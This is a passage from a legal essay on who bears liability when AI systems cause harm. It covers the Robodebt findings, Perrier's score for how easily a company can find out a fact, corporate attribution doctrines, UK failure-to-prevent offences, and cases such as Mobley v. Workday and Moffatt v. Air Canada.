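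A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found in July 2023 that officials had received warnings from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In early 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was necessary and did not make clear that the program would use averaging.

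In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the legislation did not permit this use of averaging. The department never had the advice finalized, and the program continued. The commission heard evidence that the department had a practice of leaving unfavorable advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about 15 months after the draft and two months after the Solicitor-General had also advised that it was unlawful.

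The commission did not find that everyone knew the same things:

| Who | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the program | Knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent |
| Scott Morrison | Allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed |
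| Cabinet | Approved the program without the information it needed |

Campbell had called the omission from the proposal an oversight, and Morrison rejected the findings against him.

The American test does not apply in Australia, but it helps to distinguish these people's cases. Campbell was found to have known, so there is no need to call her willfully blind. The finding about Morrison is closer to willful blindness, because he had seen a warning and did not make an obvious inquiry. But failing to ask is not necessarily a deliberate action to avoid an answer, and he could say that he trusted his officials. The officials who read the 2018 draft knew what the firm thought. The department avoided having a final opinion on file by leaving the draft unfinished, which made it easier to carry on.

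The case also shows that conclusions about what officials knew depend on who can obtain the records. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the program was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, after obtaining internal emails, draft advice and sworn testimony, the commission reached much harsher conclusions about some of the same officials. In September 2025, after lawyers had used the new evidence to challenge the settlement, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

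### Scoring what a company could find out

It takes a long investigation to establish what officials believed. It may be easier to measure how hard it would have been for them to find out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how well a company can establish a particular fact. For a given search, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *ε*).

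*T* is the time or other resources the search takes, *τ* is a reference time for a reasonable effort, and *ε* is the chance of an error somewhere in the process. The first part of the formula is higher for faster searches, and the second is higher for more reliable ones. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available search.

Errors can arise when the company retrieves documents, when an AI summarizes them, and when someone verifies the answer. If these steps are independent and work 95, 97 and 98 percent of the time, all three work about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98). Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its system has been refusing claims that contain a supporting hospital letter. With a reference time of 60 minutes and 90 percent reliability, a one-minute database query scores 1 / (1 + 1/60) × 0.9, or about 0.89. If employees had to read paper files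 for 160 hours, the score would be 1 / (1 + 160) × 0.9, or about 0.006.

Perrier treats the company as having knowledge when its score reaches a threshold, which can vary with the stakes and the legal standard. If the company ran a good enough search, it has actual knowledge of the result. If it could have run one but did not, it has *constructive knowledge*, meaning the law treats it as knowing something it should have found out. If the search was also easy and highly reliable, and someone deliberately avoided it, the company was willfully blind. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about a pattern that suggests sanctions evasion. A query could check for it in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff not to run new searches until the next scheduled audit.

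The score is useful evidence for the second part of the Supreme Court's test, because a manager who forbids a one-minute query has a harder time claiming that he was saving money. But it does not measure whether he suspected anything. The insurer could answer thousands of other questions just as quickly, and leaving them unasked does not by itself make anyone willfully blind. A court would still need evidence that the manager thought this particular answer was probably bad.

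The reference time also affects the result more than the formula suggests:

| Search, 90% reliable | Score with a 60-minute reference time | Score with a 40-hour reference time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1 hour | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 160 hours | 0.006 | 0.18 |

Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a small simulation. With that threshold and the 60-minute reference time, a search that is 90 percent reliable counts only if it takes no more than about 17 minutes. That limit would be unreasonably short for a fault that could leave patients unable to use their hands, since any sensible insurer would spend an afternoon looking for it. With the 40-hour reference time, the limit is more than 11 hours.

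Someone has to choose these numbers, because the mathematics does not determine them. Perrier leaves them to the context and suggests studying regulators' guidance and enforcement to find suitable thresholds. Legislators, regulators or courts would have to set them, because a company that set its own could choose a short reference time and a high threshold and so count as knowing almost nothing. They would also have to decide whether speed should make up for unreliability. On a yes-or-no question, a one-minute search that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin, but with the 60-minute reference time it scores about 0.49, the same as a 50-minute search that is right 90 percent of the time.

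A more serious problem is that a company with worse systems gets a lower score. Perrier's simulation uses 62 invented documents to compare a company that has a slow keyword search with one that has a language model. The keyword search missed incriminating memos that used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, so the first company scored 0 on questions about them, while the second scored 0.83. Perrier infers that the first company should have known more, and suggests that a low score across many important facts could be evidence of negligence. But negligence is a less serious finding than knowledge, so an insurer that kept its medical letters unsearchable could still benefit.

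### The incentive not to test

Critics of rules based on knowledge object more generally that a company that tests its AI system creates evidence against itself, while one that never tests can honestly say it didn't know about the errors. Suppose two insurers use the same system, which wrongly refuses 7 percent of valid claims. The first measures this, decides that a repair would cost too much, and carries on, while the second never checks. The patients suffer equally, but only the first insurer knows the error rate, and it has a report that a plaintiff's lawyer can show to a jury.

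Perrier's proposal would make the problem worse in one respect. It uses a cautiously high estimate of the error rate, which falls toward the measured rate as the company runs more tests. Suppose a one-minute search makes errors in 5 percent of its tests, and the reference time is still 60 minutes. After 1,000 tests, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 9 percent, so the search scores 0.90. After only 20 tests, the true rate could be as high as 32 percent at the same confidence level, so the search scores 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, only a company that tested the search thoroughly would count as having knowledge. Perrier would answer that using a badly tested system for an important decision can be reckless, which reduces the advantage of testing less but may not remove it.

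The doctrine of willful blindness partly answers the objection. If the second insurer's managers avoided testing because they expected to find something like the 7 percent, the lack of a report doesn't protect them. But the doctrine doesn't cover managers who never suspected anything, and a company can encourage that by hiring people who don't ask. It may also make the first small test the most dangerous one. If a pilot study of 50 claims finds six wrong refusals, the manager now has a suspicion he would otherwise have lacked. If he then orders no further tests, he is worse off legally than if he had never run the pilot.

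The objection is weaker against companies that act on what they find. An insurer that discovers the 7 percent, repairs the system and pays the affected patients has created a record of behaving well. The report harms the insurer mainly if it carries on as before, and in that case the harm is deserved. A more difficult case is an insurer that finds a problem it cannot fully repair but believes the system still does better than clinicians working alone. It would have to persuade a jury that it had weighed the risk properly, while a competitor that never measured anything would have nothing to explain.

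Juries do not always punish companies for having known about a danger. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about a flaw in the fuel tank and left it alone to save money. As Just Security recounts, the jury acquitted the company. But lawyers who advise companies have to plan for a conviction, and a criminal trial is expensive even when it ends in acquittal.

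The objection is therefore a good reason not to base liability on knowledge alone. If the insurer must pay for every wrong refusal, whether or not it knew, avoiding a test saves it nothing on the claims that patients bring, and testing could help it make fewer mistakes. A duty to test and keep records would have a similar effect, because a missing report would itself be a violation. Without either rule, a cautious lawyer might reasonably advise the manager not to check the 500 files.

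## Corporate fault when no employee knew or intended

If the manager follows that advice, a court may later find that nobody at the insurer knew the system was refusing valid claims. Many crimes and some civil wrongs require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. A company has no mind of its own, so courts have traditionally treated the state of mind of someone who works there as the company's.

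### Borrowing an employee's mind

American courts use a rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). Even a junior employee's act and state of mind become the company's if she was acting within her authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the rule in criminal law to a 1909 case in which the Supreme Court attributed the "knowledge and purposes" of a railroad's agents to the railroad.

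English courts were much stricter. Under the *identification doctrine*, only the knowledge and intent of people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" counted as the company's own. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1915 House of Lords decision. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) calls the test almost impossible to satisfy in large organizations, because courts held that even a chief executive might not have enough authority. In a small firm the owner often makes the decision personally, so the doctrine protected large companies more than small ones.

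Suppose the insurer stops using clinicians and lets its system send refusals on its own, and a statute makes it a crime to refuse a claim knowing it is valid. When the system refuses the stroke patient's claim, the insurer isn't liable under respondeat superior because no employee is guilty. The manager thought the savings would come from unnecessary care, the engineer works for another company, and nobody read the claim. For the same reason, the insurer isn't liable under the identification doctrine. It probably wouldn't be even if a claims supervisor had noticed the hospital's letter, because she would be too junior. Adding together what different employees knew, as the court did with the Bank of New England, doesn't show that the insurer knew the claim was valid if no employee saw the letter.

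Oddly, the American rule would therefore let a court convict the insurer if one clerk knowingly refused a valid claim to save it money, but not if its software wrongly refused thousands without any employee knowing.

Petrin thinks it is "possible but likely rare" for AI to cause harm for which no person or company is responsible, since harm usually follows from some failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. Petrin identifies two exceptions. In the first, everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. In the second, the offense requires knowledge or intent that nobody had. The insurer's imaginary crime falls under the second exception, although the patient could still sue for breach of contract.

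### Opaque models and proof of intent

Even when somebody at a company did have a guilty purpose, an opaque model can make it hard to prove. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, explains that a deep neural network spreads each decision over thousands of artificial neurons, so even its creators may be unable to say why it decided as it did. A lawyer can cross-examine an employee and read her emails, but cannot do this with a network. Bathaee argues that three kinds of intent test then rarely work:

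- **Effect intent.** Some laws ask whether a person intended a forbidden result, such as a manipulated stock price. If the insurer could not predict which claims its system would refuse, a prosecutor would struggle to show that it intended to refuse valid ones.
- **Basis intent.** Other laws examine a person's reasons for acting. If the insurer had to give its honest reason for refusing rehabilitation, perhaps nobody could say what the system's reason was.
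- **Gatekeeping intent.** Some claims cannot succeed without proof of a particular purpose, however serious the harm. If the insurer ran a state health plan and its system refused Black patients more often, those patients would generally have to prove discriminatory intent to win under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause.

Tests of causation can fail too, because they often ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

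Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When AI only assists a human decision, courts can mostly keep the existing tests. When it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent the system was, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. Bathaee prefers this to requiring transparency by law, which could keep small companies out of the market and effectively ban some kinds of AI. Bathaee also opposes strict liability, arguing that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee.

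The sliding scale suits the insurer well, but the case for it relies too much on explaining individual decisions. Even if nobody understood the network, the insurer could run the same claims with and without their hospital letters and see whether the letters changed the decisions. Bathaee's objection to strict liability has the same weakness as Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines, since an insurer that knows its system's error rate can set money aside for the mistakes.

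### Treating software as part of the company

Most liability requires a harmful act as well as a state of mind, and in law only people can act. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) gives the example of Wanda Holbrook, who was killed at a car plant in 2015 by an assembly robot that had entered an area where it was not supposed to be. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that had indirectly caused her death.

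Diamantis would treat what an algorithm does as a company's own act if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. These are the usual reasons for holding companies responsible for their employees. The insurer meets both conditions, because it can switch the system off and it keeps the savings. A regulator with the power to order a shutdown has some control but makes no profit, so it would not be responsible. The developer is a harder case, because if it can change the system through updates and earns a fee for each claim, the refusal might be its act as well as the insurer's. The patient, who would have no one to sue without this rule, could then sue both companies.

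Diamantis addressed the remaining question, the company's state of mind, in an earlier paper, *The Extended Corporate Mind*. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind can include things outside the brain that help them think, such as a calculator or a card index. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* summarizes the paper as arguing that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

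Taken literally, this would mean that the insurer knows the contents of every letter in every file, including letters that no practical search could find. A court would need some limit, such as the score Perrier proposes for how easily a company can establish a fact. Intent is harder to establish, because the insurer would count as intending to refuse the stroke patient's claim, which is different from intending to refuse a valid claim. Diamantis would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused the harm. One wrong refusal would then prove very little. If the system refused hundreds of claims that contained supporting letters, month after month, it would be fair to infer that the insurer accepted the wrong refusals, provided that somebody there could have noticed the pattern.

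*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the software's features as evidence about the people behind it, without attributing a mind to either the software or the company. The software's goals would be evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences evidence of foresight, and its safeguards evidence of care. For example, if the developer had trained the insurer's system to save money, with no penalty for wrong refusals, a court could ask who had chosen that goal. This would help expose a manager who hid behind the system's autonomy, but it cannot identify a guilty person if no one is guilty.

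### Reading intent from the system a company adopts

The legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of *systems intentionality* holds that a company reveals what it knows and intends through its actual procedures and practices, which may differ from its written policies. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains this with a recipe. A cook who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper secretly hopes the cake will fail. If pancakes come out instead, the cook may say it was a mistake, but has to prove it, perhaps by showing that the food processor broke down. If the cook keeps using the same recipe and pancakes keep coming out, we should conclude that the cook intends to make pancakes.

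The insurer's system includes the savings target, the cutoff, the screens employees see and what happens after a complaint. In the first month, wrong refusals could easily be a mistake. But if the insurer reverses 400 of 500 refusals on appeal and changes nothing, the wrong refusals would count as intentional, even if no employee had ever decided to refuse valid claims.

The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which concerned a private college that sold online vocational courses. The government paid the fees, and each student owed the government the fee plus 20 percent. The college knew that its recruiting agents sometimes enrolled people who were unsuitable or didn't realize they were enrolling. It had two safeguards against this, one of which was to withdraw students before their fees became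 payable if they had not used the course and could not be reached. In September 2015, when the college was losing market share, it removed both safeguards.

Barnold Law's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces much of the reasoning of two of the seven judges, Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot. They upheld a finding that the college's conduct was unconscionable, meaning it fell so far outside accepted commercial behavior that it offended conscience. The Court did not require the college to have intended students to suffer, which the college argued it never had. The trial judge had said that the case would have been quite different if the college had tried to protect students but misjudged how to do it.

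Justice Gordon went further and wrote that companies "think" and act through systems. Cheong writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that two other judges supported her reasoning and that Justice Edelman developed a related approach. But Edelman described systems built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant objects that if courts require such authority, executives could stay ignorant of an old bad practice and the company could then deny it. Gordon accepted that a system can develop gradually through practice. Her version deals better with engineered deniability, which often arises without anyone at the top approving it.

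*The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, predicts that the ruling will apply to misconduct through AI. This is plausible, but the case involved human recruiters and a deliberate change by managers who knew the risk. Like the Bank of New England case, it could probably have been decided without a new theory of the corporate mind.

Systems intentionality is also less convincing for machine learning than for written procedures. Bant assumes that a company knows the critical features of any system it runs successfully, since otherwise the system would work only by luck. That is true of a written procedure, but a trained model can work well for years without anyone knowing what it relies on. A court could fairly infer the insurer's intentions from its target, its cutoff and its response to complaints, because people chose these, but not from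 the model's inner workings. Requiring the company to prove that it made a mistake seems fair in a civil case, where it has most of the evidence, but would be more troubling in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

### British offenses that need no guilty director

Legislators can define corporate offenses that don't require proof of what the company knew or intended. Britain has done this in stages, first with corporate manslaughter and then with offenses of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and, since September 1, 2025, fraud. If an employee or agent commits a fraud to benefit a large company, the company is guilty even if no director knew, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

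On June 29, 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act replaced the identification doctrine's narrow test with a broader one. A company now commits any offense that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the organization, or in running it. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a similar rule previously covered only a list of economic crimes.

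| | Failure to prevent fraud | Section 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must commit the underlying offense | An employee, agent or other associated person | A senior manager |
| Which offenses count | Listed fraud offenses | Any offense |
| Must that person have meant to benefit the company? | Yes, or in some cases its clients | No |
| Which companies it covers | Large ones | All |
| Can good procedures be a defense? | Yes | No |

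Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) predicts that prosecutors will often find the senior-manager route easier because they need not prove an intended benefit. Both routes are still largely untested. Osborne Clarke reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the earlier senior-manager rule, in force since December 2023. Trowers & Hamlins found no reported prosecutions or deferred prosecution agreements for failure to prevent fraud by August 2026. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company avoids trial by accepting a penalty and other conditions.

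The older offenses suggest this may take years. In May 2026, after an eight-year investigation, the manufacturer Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs for failing to prevent bribery (New Law Journal, *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office*, 2026). The trial of the first company charged with failing to prevent tax evasion is provisionally set for September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

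Both routes still require a person who commits a crime, which is the larger problem when software does the work. If a claims supervisor lies to patients to save the insurer money, the insurer may be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. But if software sends the same false statements and no employee meant to deceive anyone, no one has committed fraud, so the insurer has not failed to prevent it. The insurer's manager may well count as senior under section 250, but a manager who sets a savings target without knowing how the software will meet it has probably committed no offense.

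Corporate manslaughter law comes closer to what is needed. A company commits that offense if the way it organizes its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't have to find one guilty individual. The offense covers only deaths, so it would not help the stroke patient, but Parliament could create a similar offense for serious harm caused by automated systems.

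### Directors' duty to watch

Directors can also be personally liable for failing to oversee a company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, this duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors breach it in either of two ways:

1. They make no attempt to set up a system that would bring serious legal risks to the board's attention.
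2. They set up such a system and then consciously ignore what it tells them.

Both require bad faith, so directors who make an honest but poor attempt are usually safe. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. In 2023 a Delaware court held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight.

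An insurer's board that never asked for figures on wrong refusals might be in a similar position, because deciding claims is as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But a board that received quarterly reports on the AI system's speed and savings could argue it had a reporting system. A court would then have to decide whether reports that omitted wrong refusals were an honest attempt at oversight. An opaque AI system makes this defense easier, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the system never produces.

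Petrin finds almost no judicial guidance on what directors must do about AI, but thinks their existing duties are flexible enough. Boards can learn what to ask from lawsuits by outsiders, in which courts have looked at a system's design, who controlled it, how the company managed its risks and what decisions it had delegated. Petrin's advice gives directors something to check before anyone sues them.

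The Federal Court of Australia discussed directors' own use of AI in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, a 2026 case about managers' duties. Petrin reports that the court saw nothing wrong with using AI to get through a large volume of board papers, but warned against relying on AI summaries in place of careful reading. The court also told boards to adopt a policy on AI instead of ignoring its informal use. A court that followed these comments would probably have little sympathy for directors who missed a warning about wrong refusals because a summary omitted it. The comments do not bind Delaware's courts.

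The oversight duty does little for patients directly. An insurer's directors owe it to the company, and shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

### Who pays when only the company is at fault

Critics of corporate fault worry that it lets individuals escape and punishes the wrong people. If the insurer pays a $50 million fine, the money comes from its shareholders, including some who bought their shares after the refusals, while the manager may keep his bonus. Mukherjee and Chang note that scholars still dispute whether fines can adequately punish or deter a company, which can't be imprisoned.

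British cases give the critics some support. The mining and trading company Glencore pleaded guilty to bribery in 2022, but the trial of six former employees is not due until October 2027. The oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty in 2021 to seven counts of failing to prevent bribery, and prosecutors charged two individuals more than two years later. Mondaq's *What is to come from the SFO in 2026* mentions a longstanding criticism that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes such cases, has struggled to turn companies' admissions into convictions of individuals.

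Shareholders received the savings from the wrong refusals, so making the company repay those savings takes away money it should never have had. A larger fine hurts innocent shareholders, but it also gives them a reason to demand better controls. Diamantis argues that companies are in the best position to discipline employees, and they are also in the best position to correct software.

When a company is held liable, the people who ran it can also be liable. In the Australian case, the Court also held Blake Wills liable, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company. He argued that he had not known the college's conduct was unconscionable, but the Court held that he only had to know the essential facts, not how a court would describe them. Under the Australian rule, an insurance executive who knew that reviewers could not see hospital letters, and that the system was refusing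 claims because of this, could not excuse himself by saying he thought it was normal business practice.

But Wills was liable because he knew the facts. If the insurer has arranged its work so that no executive knows them, a court could hold the company liable under Bant's theory and still have no grounds for holding any executive liable. Petrin expects AI to push the law toward company liability that depends very little on managers' personal fault. That may be fair to executives who had no reason to suspect anything, but it is too generous to those who benefited from not knowing, unless the law has made one of them responsible in advance.

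## Blaming the supplier, the user or the AI itself

An insurer that has nobody inside the company to blame can say that the developer's software was faulty, that the user should have checked the result, or that the AI acted on its own. Companies often prepare these excuses long before any harm occurs, in their contracts, their on-screen warnings and the way they describe their products.

### Contracts that separate control from knowledge

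Suppose that under the insurer's contract with the developer, the insurer makes every claim decision, the developer doesn't promise that the system's recommendations are correct, the model is the developer's trade secret, and the claims data belong to the insurer. Each of these terms is ordinary and has a respectable purpose. But together they mean that the insurer controls refusals without knowing how the system reaches its recommendations, while the developer knows how the system works but can't see which patients it has harmed.

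A longer supply chain makes this worse. The developer may license a language model from one company and text-recognition software from another. Suppose the text-recognition software skips handwritten pages, as its maker warns in the manual, and the hospital's letter is handwritten. The language model then accurately summarizes a file without the letter. Both components work as their makers promised, but the patient still loses her treatment. Somebody would have had to test the whole chain on real claims to notice the problem, and no contract gave anyone that job.

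Such divisions can also affect what a victim can prove. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and several applicants have sued it for discrimination. On May 29, 2026, a court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contract, each customer owns its data, so the court found that Workday did not control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants had sued Workday and not the employers, so they would have to get the data elsewhere. The court also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

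Neither ruling suggests that Workday arranged this deliberately. Customers have good reasons to want to own their data, and companies have good reasons to ask lawyers about discrimination. But the applicants lost access to the same evidence as they would have if someone had planned it.

A contract with a supplier gives an organization less protection against claims from victims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), points out that agreements between a supplier and its customer "do not bind consumers or regulators". The insurer may be able to make the developer reimburse it, but it still owes the patient the coverage in her policy.

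### When a supplier acts as an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform. All the employers rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that it was the employers' agent (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*). In law, an agent acts on another's behalf and under that person's control, and federal employment law covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer.

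In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley continue with claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in hiring decisions and did not just apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". *Mobley v. Workday* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) quotes Workday's offer on its website to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A supplier that advertises its product as making decisions will have difficulty describing it later as a passive tool. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that Lin also worried that companies could otherwise "escape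 liability for hiring decisions" by saying they had handed the job to someone else or to an AI.

Control is the difficult part of the theory, because employers cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang answers that an employer keeps the right to control an agent even if it seldom uses that right. The employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or override a rejection. This seems correct, and it prevents both sides from using a lack of control as an excuse, the employer by saying that it did not control the software and Workday by saying that it was therefore nobody's agent. But an employer with the right to override a rejection may still have been unable to recognize a bad one.

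A supplier's remaining defense is that it provided only a tool. Chang would exclude a database company whose product does not score applicants. Similarly, if a hospital tells its software to reject unlicensed nurses, the hospital has chosen the criterion and should have to defend it. The insurer's developer is more like Workday, because its system recommends refusals and its engineer set the cutoff. The stroke patient could not simply use Mobley's theory, though, because it relies on the wording of employment statutes.

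The case has kept going mostly against Workday. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed in the case that it processed about 1.1 billion applications. On June 22, 2026, she rejected its argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. She held that a supplier is directly liable for its own part in activities the law regulates, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. These rulings decided what the applicants may try to prove, but not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

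### Colorado's division of fault

When a supplier and its customer can both be liable, someone has to divide the fault between them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), if an automated system materially influences a decision that breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court decides how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer. The law replaced an earlier AI law in May 2026, before that one had taken effect, and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

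Suppose a screening tool unlawfully rejects an older applicant who is owed $100,000. The court puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer, which never tested the tool on older workers, and 30 percent on the employer, which ignored complaints. The developer owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The act doesn't create joint liability, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may never get the $70,000.

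The act also limits how the two companies can shift liability by contract. If their contract requires the employer to reimburse the developer for any discrimination judgment, the act voids that term to the extent that it covers the developer's own conduct, though the developer can still buy insurance. Under the act, using automated technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any obligation under state or federal law.

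A developer is not liable under the act if the deployer used its system in a way that the developer had not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This is fair to a developer whose customer ignores its instructions, but it also gives developers a reason to fill their manuals with prohibitions. Arnold & Porter advises developers in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) that their documentation will be critical in avoiding liability. This tactic seems to have limits, because a developer whose sales staff promote automatic rejections has marketed that use even if its manual forbids it.

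The act would do little for the stroke patient, because it exempts health insurers from most of its duties and its rule on dividing fault covers only discrimination. The rule that automation is no defense applies more broadly, but she hardly needs it to enforce her insurance policy. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the act.

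### Telling users to check the answer

A short warning that AI makes mistakes and that people should check its output can also shift blame to the user. Such a warning can be useful if it includes information people can act on. From "This system does not read handwritten letters", the insurer's clinician would know which files to open. "Verify all recommendations" gives her the same duty for every file and no help in carrying it out. It also conflicts with the product's purpose, because a company buys a system that summarizes files so that its employees don't have to read them.

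A Munich court considered this defense in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's AI had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). On May 28, 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating false claims about two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

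Google argued that users can check the sources for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and held Google directly liable. PPC Land summarizes its written reasons:

1. The summaries use their own words and do not just display what other websites say.
2. They contain claims that appear in none of the sources.
3. If courts treated them like ordinary search results, people harmed by invented claims would have no legal remedy.

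The third reason seems the strongest. A user who checks the sources may avoid being misled, but the publisher can't control whether anyone checks. A warning to the user is a poor defense against a claim by someone else. The insurer's patient is in the same position as the publisher, because the developer's warning appears only on the clinician's screen.

Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling and called the case one about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). In its response to the ruling, it repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026). A Berlin court decision from early June supports Google's side, because it treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability, though The Decoder notes that the context was different. The Munich ruling also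 doesn't necessarily mean that Google was at fault, because German courts can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault, whereas damages normally require it.

### Treating the AI as someone else

In the best-known attempt to blame an AI, Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's real policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay the small sum he claimed. In effect, it treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

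In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page on the site, because he had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another.

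The decision does not make companies liable for everything a chatbot says. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but Schneier gives a good reason to follow this one. If companies were liable for human writers and doctors but not for AI, they would have an incentive to replace people with AI to avoid liability.

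Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the insurer nor its developer could use this defense in a California court. But the law does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, show that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that another company was more at fault. For example, the insurer could blame the developer for building the AI badly.

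FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that companies had sometimes blamed a system for running out of control when, according to its logs, it had followed its instructions.

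These statements are not law. Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and his earlier views suggest that he would not hold developers liable for every harmful use of their products. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought the maker of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. His remarks are also in some tension with his agency's proposed statement on Colorado, which says that a law that makes automation no defense may be preempted.

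### Who gave the access

Ferguson's claim that AI systems do what they are told does not fit every incident. Two incidents from 2026 show why it is more useful to ask who gave a system its access and who could have stopped it.

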